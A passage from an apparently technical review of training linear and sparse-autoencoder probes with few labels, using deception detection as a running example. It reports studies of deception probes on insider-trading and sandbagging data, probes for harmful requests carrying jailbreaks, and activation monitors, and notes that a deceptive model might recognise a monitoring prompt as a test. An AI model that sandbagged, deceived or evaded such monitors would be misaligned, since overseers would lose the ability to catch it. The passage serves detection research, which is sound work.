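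Yoo and Skapars found a similar problem in deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes on the full activations reached an AUC of 0.87 on one insider-trading dataset, but only 0.71 on the other and 0.61 on sandbagging.

They then searched the first 100 components for a better subset. At each step they added the component that most improved the AUC on the test dataset, while still fitting the probe's weights to the role-playing data. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average and raised the two low scores to 0.93 and 0.83. Taking the same number of components in order of variance gave much lower scores on both datasets. Because the search used labels from the test dataset, its scores are an upper bound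 on what a better choice of components could achieve.

This result is stronger evidence against using variance to rank individual components than against using it to select a large initial set. All 100 candidates were high-variance components, and they contained the signal, since probes trained on the test datasets with these 100 inputs reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.95. But the role-playing data led the probe to rely on patterns that didn't transfer.

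Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing components without using labels from the test datasets. They asked a language model to describe the examples at the two ends of each component and rate how well the contrast between them would generalise. The 19 top-rated components gave 0.88 on the harder insider-trading dataset, but only 0.66 on sandbagging. This approach is promising, but they tested it on only one model and one training dataset.

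### Massive activations

In many language models, a few entries of the activation take extremely large values at a few tokens, often the first token of the text. Researchers call these massive activations and link them to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of the text's content. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how massive activations affect principal components in ten models. In the middle layers, the first component accounted for 70% (Gemma-2-9B) to 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance.

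They also trained probes on the full activations, on the activations without the first component, and on the first component alone. The four tasks covered sentiment, news topics and emotions, with up to 2,000 training examples per class. They averaged the activations over the first 64 tokens. The table shows the average accuracy for five of the eight models, along with the first component's share of the variance, which was measured separately.

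| Model | First component's share of variance | Share without the first token | Accuracy, full activation | Accuracy, first component removed | Accuracy, first component alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 38.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 86.2% | 86.3% | 38.7% |
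| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 67% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 39.7% |

Random guessing would give about 35% accuracy on these tasks, so the component with nearly all the variance carried almost no information about the labels. Removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in all eight models.

With a fixed K, a useless first component takes up only one input. A rule that keeps 95% of the variance would keep only that component on GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B, and the probe would do little better than guessing.

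Dropping the first token solves the problem for GPT-2 and for Llama-3.1-8B with its usual start-of-text token. For Gemma-2-2B, the researcher must drop all special tokens, which lowers the first component's share to 15%. Neither step helps for Qwen-2.5-7B. She should check the first component's share after dropping these tokens and, if it is still very large, scale the entries or remove the component. The share also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93% in the middle layer and 11% in the last.

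The component matters to the network even though it is useless to these probes. When Delisle and Tan replaced it with its average value in Qwen-2.5-7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 nats per token. Removing it before fitting a probe is reasonable, but an attribution that leaves it out could miss something the output depends on.

### Sweeps over K

Several studies check whether their results depend on the number of components. Yao and colleagues trained a probe based on the difference of class means on 64 components and on the full activation. Their Twitter dataset had 3,200 training examples and their Reddit dataset had 384. The AUC differed by less than one percentage point between the two versions across models and layers.

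They took this as support for also using 64 components with their logistic regressions and support vector machines, though they did not test those on the full activation in the same way. They reasoned that later components could add little because the 64th explained well under 1% of the variance. But 500 components that each explain 0.1% would together explain half the variance. In Gemma-2-9B, Delisle and Tan found that the 64 components after the first left 52% of the remaining variance unexplained.

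A difference of means is also the probe least likely to get worse when low-variance directions are dropped, because it gives them little weight anyway. In the two-direction example, its AUC is 0.76 with or without the second direction. Dropping that direction would lower the AUC of a probe that weights each direction by its reliability from 0.94 to 0.76. So the comparison by Yao and colleagues doesn't establish that 64 components are enough for a trained probe.

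Kazei tried 4, 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64 components on Qwen3-1.7B, whose activations have 2,048 entries. The probes predicted, for example, whether the model would answer a factual question correctly, or whether it would refuse rather than give a wrong answer. The dataset had 784 questions, and the smallest task used 153 of them. For each task, the best accuracy across layers varied by at most five percentage points across these settings. The sweep did not include the full activation, so it can't show whether projecting helped. Choosing the best layer separately for each number of components can also hide losses at a particular layer.

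A five-point range is large enough to affect some of Kazei's conclusions. The correctness probe beat the best question-only baseline by 2.4 points, so the choice of K could matter there. The refusal result is less sensitive to that choice, with a margin of 7.4 points. Refusals also lie along dominant directions. Two components gave 86.9% accuracy at one layer, compared with 89.4% for the best 16-component probe and 73.2% for always guessing the more common class.

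A projection can be good enough for detection and still lose most of a direction that affects behaviour. Kazei found an SAE latent that fires on the openings of refusals, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Moving the activation far enough along this latent's direction made a refusal opening the most likely next token for all 30 wrong answers tested. Yet the 16 components captured at most 14% of the direction's squared length. Adding the latent to the probe didn't improve its AUC of 0.944, because the components already contained the same information about the label.

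In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), using 100 components instead of the full activation changed the score of one of the probes by at most 0.006. This is good evidence that the projection did no harm on that task, but it brought no noticeable benefit either.

A flat curve over K means that the extra components neither added much signal nor caused much overfitting at that number of labels. With 40 labels, the extra components may cause more overfitting, and the curve may no longer be flat. The researcher could check this by varying the number of labels along with K, as Njaradi and colleagues did.

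### One direction: the difference of class means

The most extreme projection keeps a single direction. The simplest choice is the difference between the average positive and the average negative activation,

w = μ₊ − μ₋,

and the score of an activation x is w · x. Unlike principal component analysis, this uses the labels. It involves no optimisation and cannot assign huge weights to make the training examples fit, which makes it attractive when labels are few.

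The difference of means still picks up noise from every original feature. Suppose all 3,584 entries vary independently with standard deviation 1 within each class, and the true class averages are 4 apart. The ideal direction would have an AUC of 0.998. With 20 examples per class, the estimated difference has a noise variance of 0.1 along each direction. This adds up to 358, compared with a squared true gap of 16, and the AUC on new examples is only about 0.72. Projecting first onto 50 directions that contain the whole gap raises the AUC to 0.99. If they contain only half of the squared gap, the AUC is still 0.94. Fifty inputs would ruin an unpenalised least-squares fit, but they are safe here because the difference of means does not require inverting a covariance matrix.

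The other weakness is that the difference of means ignores how the activations vary within each class. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this with

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. This gives more weight to directions where the classes differ reliably, even if the difference is small. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, it is the best possible linear probe. In the two-direction example, it reaches the AUC of 0.94.

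With fewer examples than features, the researcher can't compute this formula directly. After she subtracts the two class averages, her 40 transcripts show variation along at most 38 directions. The estimated variance is zero along the other 3,546, so the inverse doesn't exist. Shrinkage replaces the estimated covariance Σ̂ with

(1 − λ)Σ̂ + λvI,

where v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the result is the plain difference of means, and at λ = 0 it is the uncorrected discriminant. At λ = 0.1 no direction has a variance below 0.1v, which limits how far the inverse can magnify noise.

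She can also estimate the covariance from unlabelled conversations of the same kind. This estimate includes the gap between the classes as well as the variation within them, which changes the length of w but not its direction. She still needs some shrinkage unless the conversations far outnumber the 3,584 entries.

Least-squares probes can also magnify noise. Without a penalty, the weight on each principal component is its covariance with the label divided by its variance, so a component with almost no variance can get a very large weight. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses these covariances and variances to explain why unpenalised probes find directions that are unfaithful under intervention, meaning that changing the activation along them doesn't have the effect expected from the probe.

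The corrected and uncorrected directions can differ a lot. Comparing refusals with wrong answers, Kazei found a cosine similarity of 0.46 between the difference of means and the trained probe's direction. The difference of means lay almost entirely in the plane of the first two components and also reflected the topics of the questions and words such as "currently". The probe's direction was closer to the covariance-corrected difference.

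*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for six properties. One shared component, which the paper interprets as a signal that someone had modified the prompt, dominated the differences of means, while the trained probes' directions were nearly perpendicular to each other. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so this alone doesn't show that the probes found six distinct properties.

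A trained probe's advantage over the difference of means may depend on the number of labels. Yao and colleagues' trained probes clearly outperformed it on the Twitter dataset, which had 3,200 training examples, but were only slightly better on the Reddit dataset, which had 384. We would expect this pattern if trained probes need more labels, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026), one direction appears to be enough to separate mathematical problems from factual questions. Nabi recorded the activations of Qwen3-0.6B at the last token of 200 prompts of each kind, similar in length. At its best layer, the difference of means separated the groups with an AUC of 1.00 and 99.75% accuracy on held-out examples. A probe on all 1,024 entries of the activations did exactly as well at its own best layer.

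Nabi interprets the match as evidence against an encoding spread over several directions. This evidence is weak because both probes are at the ceiling, so the full one had no room to do better. Nabi acknowledges that a classifier using only word frequencies reached 96% accuracy and an AUC of 0.99. One direction can also combine several separate properties, such as vocabulary and format, so its success doesn't mean that the network represents the distinction as a single feature.

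The direction also changed with further training. Nabi compared the base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematical problems. The difference of means still separated the groups, but its average cosine similarity to the original direction was only 0.45. Researchers should therefore re-estimate a direction after such training.

### Random projection and partial least squares

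Random projection multiplies the activations by a matrix of random numbers. It needs neither labels nor unlabelled text, and it roughly preserves the distances between points if K is large enough. For 40 points, the standard guarantee of keeping every squared distance within 20% requires about 850 dimensions, which is far too many to prevent overfitting with 40 labels. But ten random directions keep on average only 10/3,584, or 0.3%, of the squared length of any given direction. Random projection is therefore more useful as a control, because comparing the first ten principal components with ten random directions shows whether ranking by variance improves prediction.

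Partial least squares uses the labels to choose its directions. It weights each feature by its covariance with the label. If the label is yes-or-no, this gives exactly the difference of class means. It then removes the part of the features that this direction explains and repeats the calculation on the rest. With enough rounds it reaches the ordinary least-squares fit, so the number of rounds sets how far the probe moves from the difference of means towards that fit.

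This can recover a low-variance direction that principal component analysis would drop. But keeping K small protects less against overfitting than it does with principal component analysis, because each new direction is another chance to fit the labels. The researcher must therefore repeat every round without the test examples when estimating performance. With 40 labels, one or two rounds are a sensible limit.

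## Selecting a few features

Selection works best when one or a few features already capture the concept. The 3,584 entries of an activation rarely meet this condition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explains that a language model should work equally well if these entries were rotated onto different axes, which leaves little reason for a concept to line up with any one entry. SAE latents are meant to provide better axes, so most work on selection starts from them.

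### The procedure

The researcher passes each of her 40 activations through the SAE encoder, which gives a table of 40 rows and 16,384 columns. For each latent, she subtracts its average on the honest transcripts from its average on the deceptive ones. She ranks the latents by the absolute value of this difference and keeps the top k. She then fits a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those k columns.

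An L1 penalty adds t times the sum of the absolute weights to the error. Unlike an L2 penalty, whose pull on a weight fades as the weight approaches zero, it pulls with constant strength. Weights that don't reduce the error enough therefore end up at exactly zero, which makes the penalty a second round of selection. If two latents fire on the same transcripts, the ranking keeps both, but the L1 penalty often keeps only one.

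The right number of features to keep is unclear. Kantamneni and colleagues used 16 for probes that are easy to interpret and 128 for better performance. Tyagi and Heimersheim used 1,024, even with a single positive example, because they wanted a strong baseline and earlier work had found that keeping more features improves performance, with the gains tapering off at around 512.

### Scale and other rankings

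The difference of means depends on how large a latent's values are, as well as on how well it separates the classes. Suppose three latents behave as follows on the 40 transcripts:

- The loud latent fires on all of them, averaging 20 on the deceptive transcripts and 18 on the honest ones, with a standard deviation of 5 within each class.
- The clean latent fires at strength 1 on 18 of the 20 deceptive transcripts and on no honest ones.
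- The rare latent fires once, at strength 1, on a deceptive transcript.

| Latent | AUC | Difference of means | Difference divided by average activation | Correlation with label | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 0.61 | **2.00** | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.90 | **2.00** | **0.90** | **0.76** |
| Rare | 0.53 | 0.05 | **2.00** | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Ranking latents by difference of means puts the loud latent first, although the clean one is a far better detector. Even a latent of pure noise that varies as much as the loud one would outrank the clean latent in more than half of samples this size.

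Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge this weakness and suggest dividing by each latent's average activation. They add that, according to Kantamneni and colleagues, normalising helps for k below 32 and matters little above that. But with few labels, dividing by the average creates a new problem, because the ratio reaches its maximum of 2 for any latent that fires in only one class, even if it fires only once. If all 16,384 latents fired at the average rate, about 6,100 would fire on exactly one of the 40 transcripts and tie with the clean latent for first place.

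Dividing the difference between the class means by the standard deviation within the classes is safer. An F-test does this by comparing the variance between the classes with the variance within them, and for two classes it ranks features in the same order as their absolute correlation with the label. The L1 penalty requires a similar correction, because a latent with small values needs a large weight, and large weights are penalized more. Rescaling every latent to the same standard deviation before fitting removes this bias against latents with small values.

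Mutual information measures how much a latent reduces uncertainty about the label. Delisle and Tan calculated it from whether each latent fired, which makes scale irrelevant but discards how strongly the latent fired. The loud latent scores zero because it fires on every transcript. Strength can also matter to the probe. When Kantamneni and colleagues replaced latents with yes-or-no values in one experiment, the probes got worse.

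Tree-based ranking trains many small decision trees on all the latents together and scores each latent by how much it improves their predictions. Unlike the other rankings, it can find a latent that is useful only in combination with another. *SAE-FiRE* (Zhang, Liu and Du, 2025) compared it with the F-test for predicting from a company's earnings call whether its next earnings would beat or miss forecasts. The AUC was 0.657 for trees and 0.646 for the F-test with latents from Gemma-2-2B, and 0.668 and 0.664 respectively with latents from Gemma-2-9B.

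These small gains came with 6,147 training transcripts, and the best k was about 1,500 for the smaller model and 4,500 for the larger. With 40 labels, a search for combinations would probably find mostly patterns that arose by chance.

### How selection uses up labels

All of these rankings compare every latent with the labels, so a small k protects less against overfitting than it appears to. A linear probe with 16 inputs chosen in advance can separate only about 17% of the possible labellings of 40 transcripts. But if the researcher picks the best 16 of 16,384 noise latents, even the weakest of them correlates with the label at about 0.50. Their sum, with the right signs, correlates with the label at about 0.93 in her sample and at zero on new transcripts. A real deception latent with a correlation of 0.5 would have only about an even chance of being selected.

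Selection can still work if one latent correlates with the concept much more strongly than any noise latent does by chance. By the rough formula used earlier, the largest chance correlation among 16,384 latents is 0.93 with 10 labels, 0.62 with 40 and 0.42 with 100. The clean latent, with a correlation of 0.90, would stand out with 40 labels but not with 10.

The researcher can also drop some latents without using labels, such as those that almost never fire on unlabelled conversations. This removes many rare latents that look perfect by chance. It does little to reduce other chance correlations, since cutting the candidates to 2,000 lowers the largest one only from 0.62 to 0.56.

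A researcher who estimates performance by cross-validation has to repeat the ranking within each training fold, as Delisle and Tan did. They also trained probes on 20 randomly chosen active latents. This is a useful control, because if random latents do about as well as the top-ranked ones, the ranking has contributed little.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this procedure on all 113 of their tasks, using last-token activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They compared it with five baselines that read the ordinary activations:

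- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression on up to 100 principal components
- a nearest-neighbour classifier
- boosted decision trees
- a small neural network

Each baseline had ten candidate settings. The SAE probes combined three SAE widths (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents) with a k of 16 or 128.

To imitate a practitioner who has to choose a method beforehand, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data for each task and recorded its AUC on the test set. Reporting whichever method did best on the test set would have rewarded luck. They did this selection once with only the baselines available and once with the SAE probes added.

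With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues then repeated the comparison at 20 training sizes between 2 and 1,024. The SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain at any size, or when one class was much rarer than the other. Because wrong training labels make validation unreliable, the team tested that case by comparing a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage. The results for few labels, unbalanced classes and wrong labels also held on Llama-3.1-8B.

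Choosing a method by validation AUC barely worked at the smallest training sizes. With 4 to 12 examples, each validation round held out only two, and most methods scored a perfect AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the SAE probes, starting with the narrowest SAE and the larger k. The experiment therefore came close to comparing two policies, always using a 128-latent SAE probe and using one of the baselines. It shows that the SAE probe is no better as a default when labels are very scarce. It doesn't show whether the SAE probe helps on particular tasks, but a researcher with ten labels couldn't identify those tasks by validation.

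Two of their choices could have biased the comparison in opposite directions. They picked layer 20 because the baselines did best there, although the SAE might have represented some concepts better at another layer. They also used test results from the 1,024-example setting to choose the SAEs and values of k, which slightly favoured the SAE probes.

The AUC of the SAE probes rose with k on almost all datasets, up to the largest value tried, 512. The rise was gradual on most tasks, which suggests that the signal was spread over many latents. When the signal is spread out, a short list of latents misses some of it, and lengthening the list gives up much of the protection against overfitting.

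They also tested whether removing irrelevant latents would help probes on new kinds of data. For three tasks on which SAE probes had transferred poorly, they took the eight latents with the largest difference of means and had one language model describe what each latent responds to. A second model ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task and marked down any that looked spurious. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on the new data by 0.024 for detecting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for judging whether a sentence answers a question. Pruning failed on the third task, recognising politicians, where the probe needed all eight latents.

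Even the successful cases recovered only a small part of the performance the probes had lost on the new data. For "living room", the new data were French translations, and the top-ranked latent's AUC fell from 0.99 on the English test set to 0.64 on the French one because it didn't fire on the French phrase. Its description was accurate for English, so no check for spurious latents would have caught the problem. Of the eight latents, the one with the highest AUC on the French data (0.65) had the lowest-ranked description, which was about laboratory equipment.

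### The earlier result for small samples

The same researchers had been more optimistic in an earlier forum post. It covered over 60 datasets and reported an advantage for SAE probes when there were fewer than about 100 training examples. The SAE probe beat the best baseline 27% of the time across all training sizes, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples.

For each dataset, the post picked the best of five baselines by test score, which favored the baselines. But it also used test scores to pick the SAE, and it counted wins that a practitioner couldn't have predicted. A method that wins 35% of the time and usually loses otherwise is useful only if you can tell in advance when it will win. The post also noted that the SAE probes' wins and losses were both largest at small training sizes. When the later study chose methods by validation and averaged the test results, the SAE probes'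 advantage disappeared.

Stronger baselines removed much of another apparent advantage of SAE probes. On 60 datasets, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still used a single token. Kantamneni and colleagues then added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, and the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

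### Harmful requests in new forms

A probe with only a few inputs might still generalise better to new kinds of data, since it has fewer ways to pick up irrelevant patterns. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected this when they trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. They had 4,046 training examples, some containing jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. The 3,850 examples in the shifted test set came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks. This set also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request for synonyms of words in a dangerous question.

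A linear probe on the full activation reached an AUC of 1.0 on ordinary validation data and above 0.999 on the shifted set. A probe on the best single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data well. With about 20 latents, the probe was nearly perfect on ordinary data but clearly worse than the full probe on the shifted set. Results were similar whether the latents were chosen by difference of means or by L1 regression. Further training the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap to the full probe.

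Part of the loss came from information that the SAE discarded, which choosing better latents can't restore. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. On familiar data, its AUC was only 0.002 below that of a probe trained on the original activations, but on the shifted set it was 0.048 below.

This experiment used over 4,000 labels, so it provides little evidence about overfitting in small samples. But it weakens the case that a probe on a few meaningful latents will be more robust. Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or irrelevant patterns may have latents that are just as clean.

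The latents were more useful for finding problems in the data. One top-ranked latent responded to question marks, which led Smith and colleagues to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the full probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues also found their similar full-stop problem with an ordinary probe, by looking at which tokens the probe scored highest in general text.

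### Monitoring with few labels

Tillman and Mossing obtained better results for SAE probes at OpenAI in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025). They trained probes on a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews, and varied the number of positive training examples. For each of about 512,000 latents, they took the maximum over all tokens, then kept the 1,000 with the largest difference of means. These probes generally outperformed probes on the last token's activation, except on sentiment when there were few labels.

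The gain seems to have come mostly from using every token. SAE probes that took the maximum over all tokens did much better than those limited to the last token. On sentiment, the last-token probes did better, probably because the last token already holds most of the signal and the others add noise. Taking the maximum of each entry of the ordinary activations didn't help, which makes sense if single entries have no particular meaning. SAE latents may therefore be a good basis for combining tokens, but the main comparison didn't include a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to.

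The number of latents mattered little. About 1,000 was best regardless of the number of labels, and ten were competitive for harassment when labels were plentiful. Tests on new kinds of data gave mixed results, with SAE probes doing worse in two of four comparisons than last-token probes that had performed equally well on familiar data.

Tillman and Mossing's most label-efficient method in the study selected no features. It added a question to the end of the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and trained an ordinary probe on the model's last activation. Its advantage over a probe without the question was largest when labels were few. The question probably makes the model gather the relevant information in one place, so the probe has less to learn. For a researcher with 40 transcripts, this method is worth trying before searching through latents, although it requires running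 the model again on each text. It could also fail if a deceptive model recognises the question as a test.

### Changing the SAE

Better latents might make selection easier. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens instead of on single-token activations. One version reconstructs that average, and another predicts the average of a neighbouring passage in the same document. Predicting a neighbour favours information that both passages share, such as their subject, over exact wording.

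They tested the latents by sorting scientific papers into eight fields, with between 1 and 256 labelled papers per field and five random samples at each size. The neighbour-predicting SAE had the highest average accuracy across these sizes. It also classified 82.9% of later papers correctly after training on earlier ones. However, the test compared only SAEs, so it doesn't show whether any of them would beat a probe on the ordinary activations. The probes also used all 65,536 latents rather than a selected few. And a paper's field is the kind of information that neighbouring passages share, whereas a lie may occupy a single sentence.

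In another experiment, Wang and colleagues picked one latent per SAE for each of five kinds of reasoning and tested it on passages rewritten without the usual cue words. For backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan for another, the latent from the SAE that reconstructs passage averages detected 66% of these passages. Latents from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%, apparently because they relied on words such as "wait". The test was especially hard on the token-level SAEs because the rewriting removed words known to activate their latents, but it still shows that a top-ranked latent can respond to a cue word instead of the concept.

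SAE latents have also done well with few labels outside language. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025) used a protein model's activations to predict how well protein variants function. With as few as 24 labelled sequences, SAE latents matched or beat the model's ordinary activations. Protein properties may correspond to single latents more often than deception does.

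### The case for messier data

Defenders of SAE probes argue that tidy benchmarks understate their value. The main evidence comes from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire's own study of a system it built with its customer Rakuten. The system finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to an AI agent. To avoid training on customers' private data, Goodfire and Rakuten trained the probes on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones.

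SAE probes found more of the private information in real messages than probes on ordinary activations did, including probes that learn which tokens to attend to. They also did better when some training labels were wrong. However, they had no advantage on English-only data from the training distribution. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched them at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat them under a looser criterion.

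This result is evidence for using SAE latents, but not for selecting a few of them, because the main SAE probe was a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that could use all 32,768 latents. The task also differed from the earlier ones in many ways, so it's hard to tell why the result was different. Goodfire suggests that the shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier work, and that labelling individual tokens or using Japanese text may have mattered.

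Goodfire's other hypothesis is that probes trained on small datasets generalise worse with a wider SAE, because a wider SAE tends to split a concept across more latents. Its own SAE had eight times as many latents as the activation had entries, compared with 32 times in most of the earlier work. Tyagi and Heimersheim got worse results on spam from an SAE with 262,000 latents than from one with 16,384, though the wider one also had fewer latents active at a time. Kantamneni and colleagues found that width made almost no difference on average across many SAEs, but they used up to 1,024 labels, which gives a probe a better chance of finding all the latents that a concept is split across.

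## Grouping features into categories

A wide SAE may split one concept across many latents, in which case a short list of latents misses most of it. Grouping tries to fix this by combining related latents into a single input for the probe. The researcher has to decide which latents count as similar, how to merge each group into one number, and how many groups to form. None of these decisions requires labels, so she can save her 40 labelled transcripts for fitting the probe.

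### Correlation and co-firing

The usual measure of similarity between two features is their correlation across many texts. Features that rise and fall together probably reflect the same underlying factor, and averaging them cancels part of the noise in each.

Suppose ten features each have variance 1 and every pair correlates at 0.3, because each feature is the sum of one shared factor and independent noise. The factor contributes 0.3 of each feature's variance, so a single feature correlates with it at √0.3, or 0.55. Averaging the ten features leaves the factor's contribution at 0.3 but reduces the noise variance from 0.7 to 0.07, so the average correlates with the factor at √(0.3/0.37), or 0.90.

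If the factor correlates with deception at 0.7, a single feature correlates with deception at 0.38 and the average of the features at 0.63. On 40 transcripts, the best of 16,384 noise features typically reaches a correlation of about 0.6, so the average might be distinguishable from noise, but a single feature would not be.

A penalised probe gets part of this benefit without grouping the features. The direction along which all ten features rise together has a variance of 3.7, compared with 0.7 for every other direction among them. With t = 1, ridge regression keeps 79% of the weight on the shared direction and 41% of the weight on each of the others.

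The correlations should be estimated from unlabelled text, because the 40 transcripts would produce too many strong correlations by chance. *Correlated variables in regression* (Bühlmann, Rütimann and colleagues, 2012) gives the largest error among the estimated correlations of p features as roughly √(ln p / n), where n is the number of independent samples. For 16,384 latents and 100,000 independent positions, this error is about 0.01.

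SAE latents are zero most of the time, so the correlation between two of them depends largely on how often they fire together. A researcher can measure this by dividing the number of positions where both latents fire by the number where at least one does. With enough text, she can detect a connection even between rare latents. Two unrelated latents that each fire on one position in 1,000 would fire together about 0.1 times in 100,000 positions, so five joint firings would be strong evidence of a connection. Counting by passage instead of by position also catches latents that respond to different words in the same passages.

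### Split concepts and absorbed ones

Grouping latents by correlation or co-firing fails when a concept's latents never fire together. Suppose an SAE has ten latents for ten kinds of deception, such as false excuses and invented sources. Each fires on two of the 20 deceptive transcripts and on no honest one, and no two fire on the same transcript.

Each of these latents alone is weak evidence, because two transcripts chosen at random would both be deceptive with probability (20 choose 2) / (40 choose 2), or about 0.24. The sum of all ten latents fires on exactly the 20 deceptive transcripts. Choosing 20 transcripts at random would produce that set with probability 1 / (40 choose 20), or about 7 in 10¹².

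The second probability holds only if the researcher formed the group without looking at the labels. Otherwise she could build an equally perfect group from rare noise latents.

Correlation clustering would miss this group because its latents look unrelated. Any two of them correlate at −0.05 on the transcripts, and their correlation would be practically zero in ordinary text, where each would fire less often. Methods based on variance would also miss it. The direction along which all ten latents rise together has half the variance of any other direction among them, so principal component analysis would drop it first and ridge would shrink it most. A good grouping could add something that a penalty can't, but only if the similarity measure draws on other information.

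Real SAEs split concepts in this way. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied latents that respond to a word's first letter. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". This is ordinary feature splitting, and adding the two latents recovers the broader concept. They fitted one probe to the k best latents and another to the k + 1 best, and counted a split if the extra latent raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. This test needs many labels, which are easy to get for first letters, so it doesn't help a researcher with only 40 labelled examples.

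They also describe a less obvious problem, which they call feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on some inputs because a more specific latent already represents the general feature there. This happens because SAEs are trained to use few latents at a time. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE could represent it by firing one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short". But it can use one fewer latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent's direction and firing only that latent.

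Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a small simulation with four features at right angles. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed one feature so that it fired only when a more common one did. The latent for the common feature now fired only when the rarer feature was absent, and the other latent's direction became the sum of the two features.

The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short", where a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as much as the first latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting the "short" latent to zero affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than zeroing any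 other latent did. This effect disappeared when the team removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before zeroing it. The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in SAEs that were wider or had fewer latents active at a time.

A grouping that joins the obvious latents for a concept will therefore still miss cases where a more specific latent has absorbed the concept. A probe on the ordinary activations avoids this problem, because the "starts with S" direction is present in the activation whichever latent represents it. Grouping latents is thus largely a way to correct a problem the SAE introduced. In these tests, no SAE's best latent performed as well as a probe on the ordinary activations.

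### Directions and descriptions

The researcher can also compare the latents' decoder directions by cosine similarity, which requires no text and can be high even if the latents never fire together. In the simulation, the absorbed feature and the latent that absorbed it would have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so clustering by direction would group them together.

In the real case, the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, and the main latent had about 0.6. If the two latents shared only the probe's direction, their similarity to each other would be about 0.07. That is higher than two random directions in 2,304 dimensions would usually have, but clustering by direction would still be more likely to group "short" with other words about length than with the main latent.

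A single direction also leaves out the contexts in which a latent fires. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) represents each latent by the activations at the tokens where it fires most strongly, weighted by how strongly it fires on each token. The distance between two latents is the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set of activations into the other.

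They compared this distance with several others for grouping the latents that contribute to a model's output. For each group, a language model wrote a caption based on half of the latents, then had to pick out another member from among latents of other groups. The table shows its accuracy for 50 latents in five groups.

| Similarity measure | Gemma-2-2B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations where the latent fires | 60% | 69% |
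| Sorting by a language model | 58% | 65% |
| Distance between decoder directions | 55% | 56% |
| Cosine similarity of decoder directions | 52% | 69% |

The differences are modest. The latents came from different layers, which makes their directions harder to compare, whereas the researcher's latents all come from one layer. The score also measures whether a language model can interpret a group, which doesn't show whether the group helps a probe.

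Sorting latents by their written descriptions is the most promising way to recover the ten deception latents, because "invents a source" and "gives a false excuse" are related in meaning even if they rarely fire together. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a simple version for clustering texts. A language model turns a query into a few key phrases, and the method keeps the latents whose descriptions are closest in meaning to each phrase, for instance the top 100. The researcher could make each phrase a category and add up its latents.

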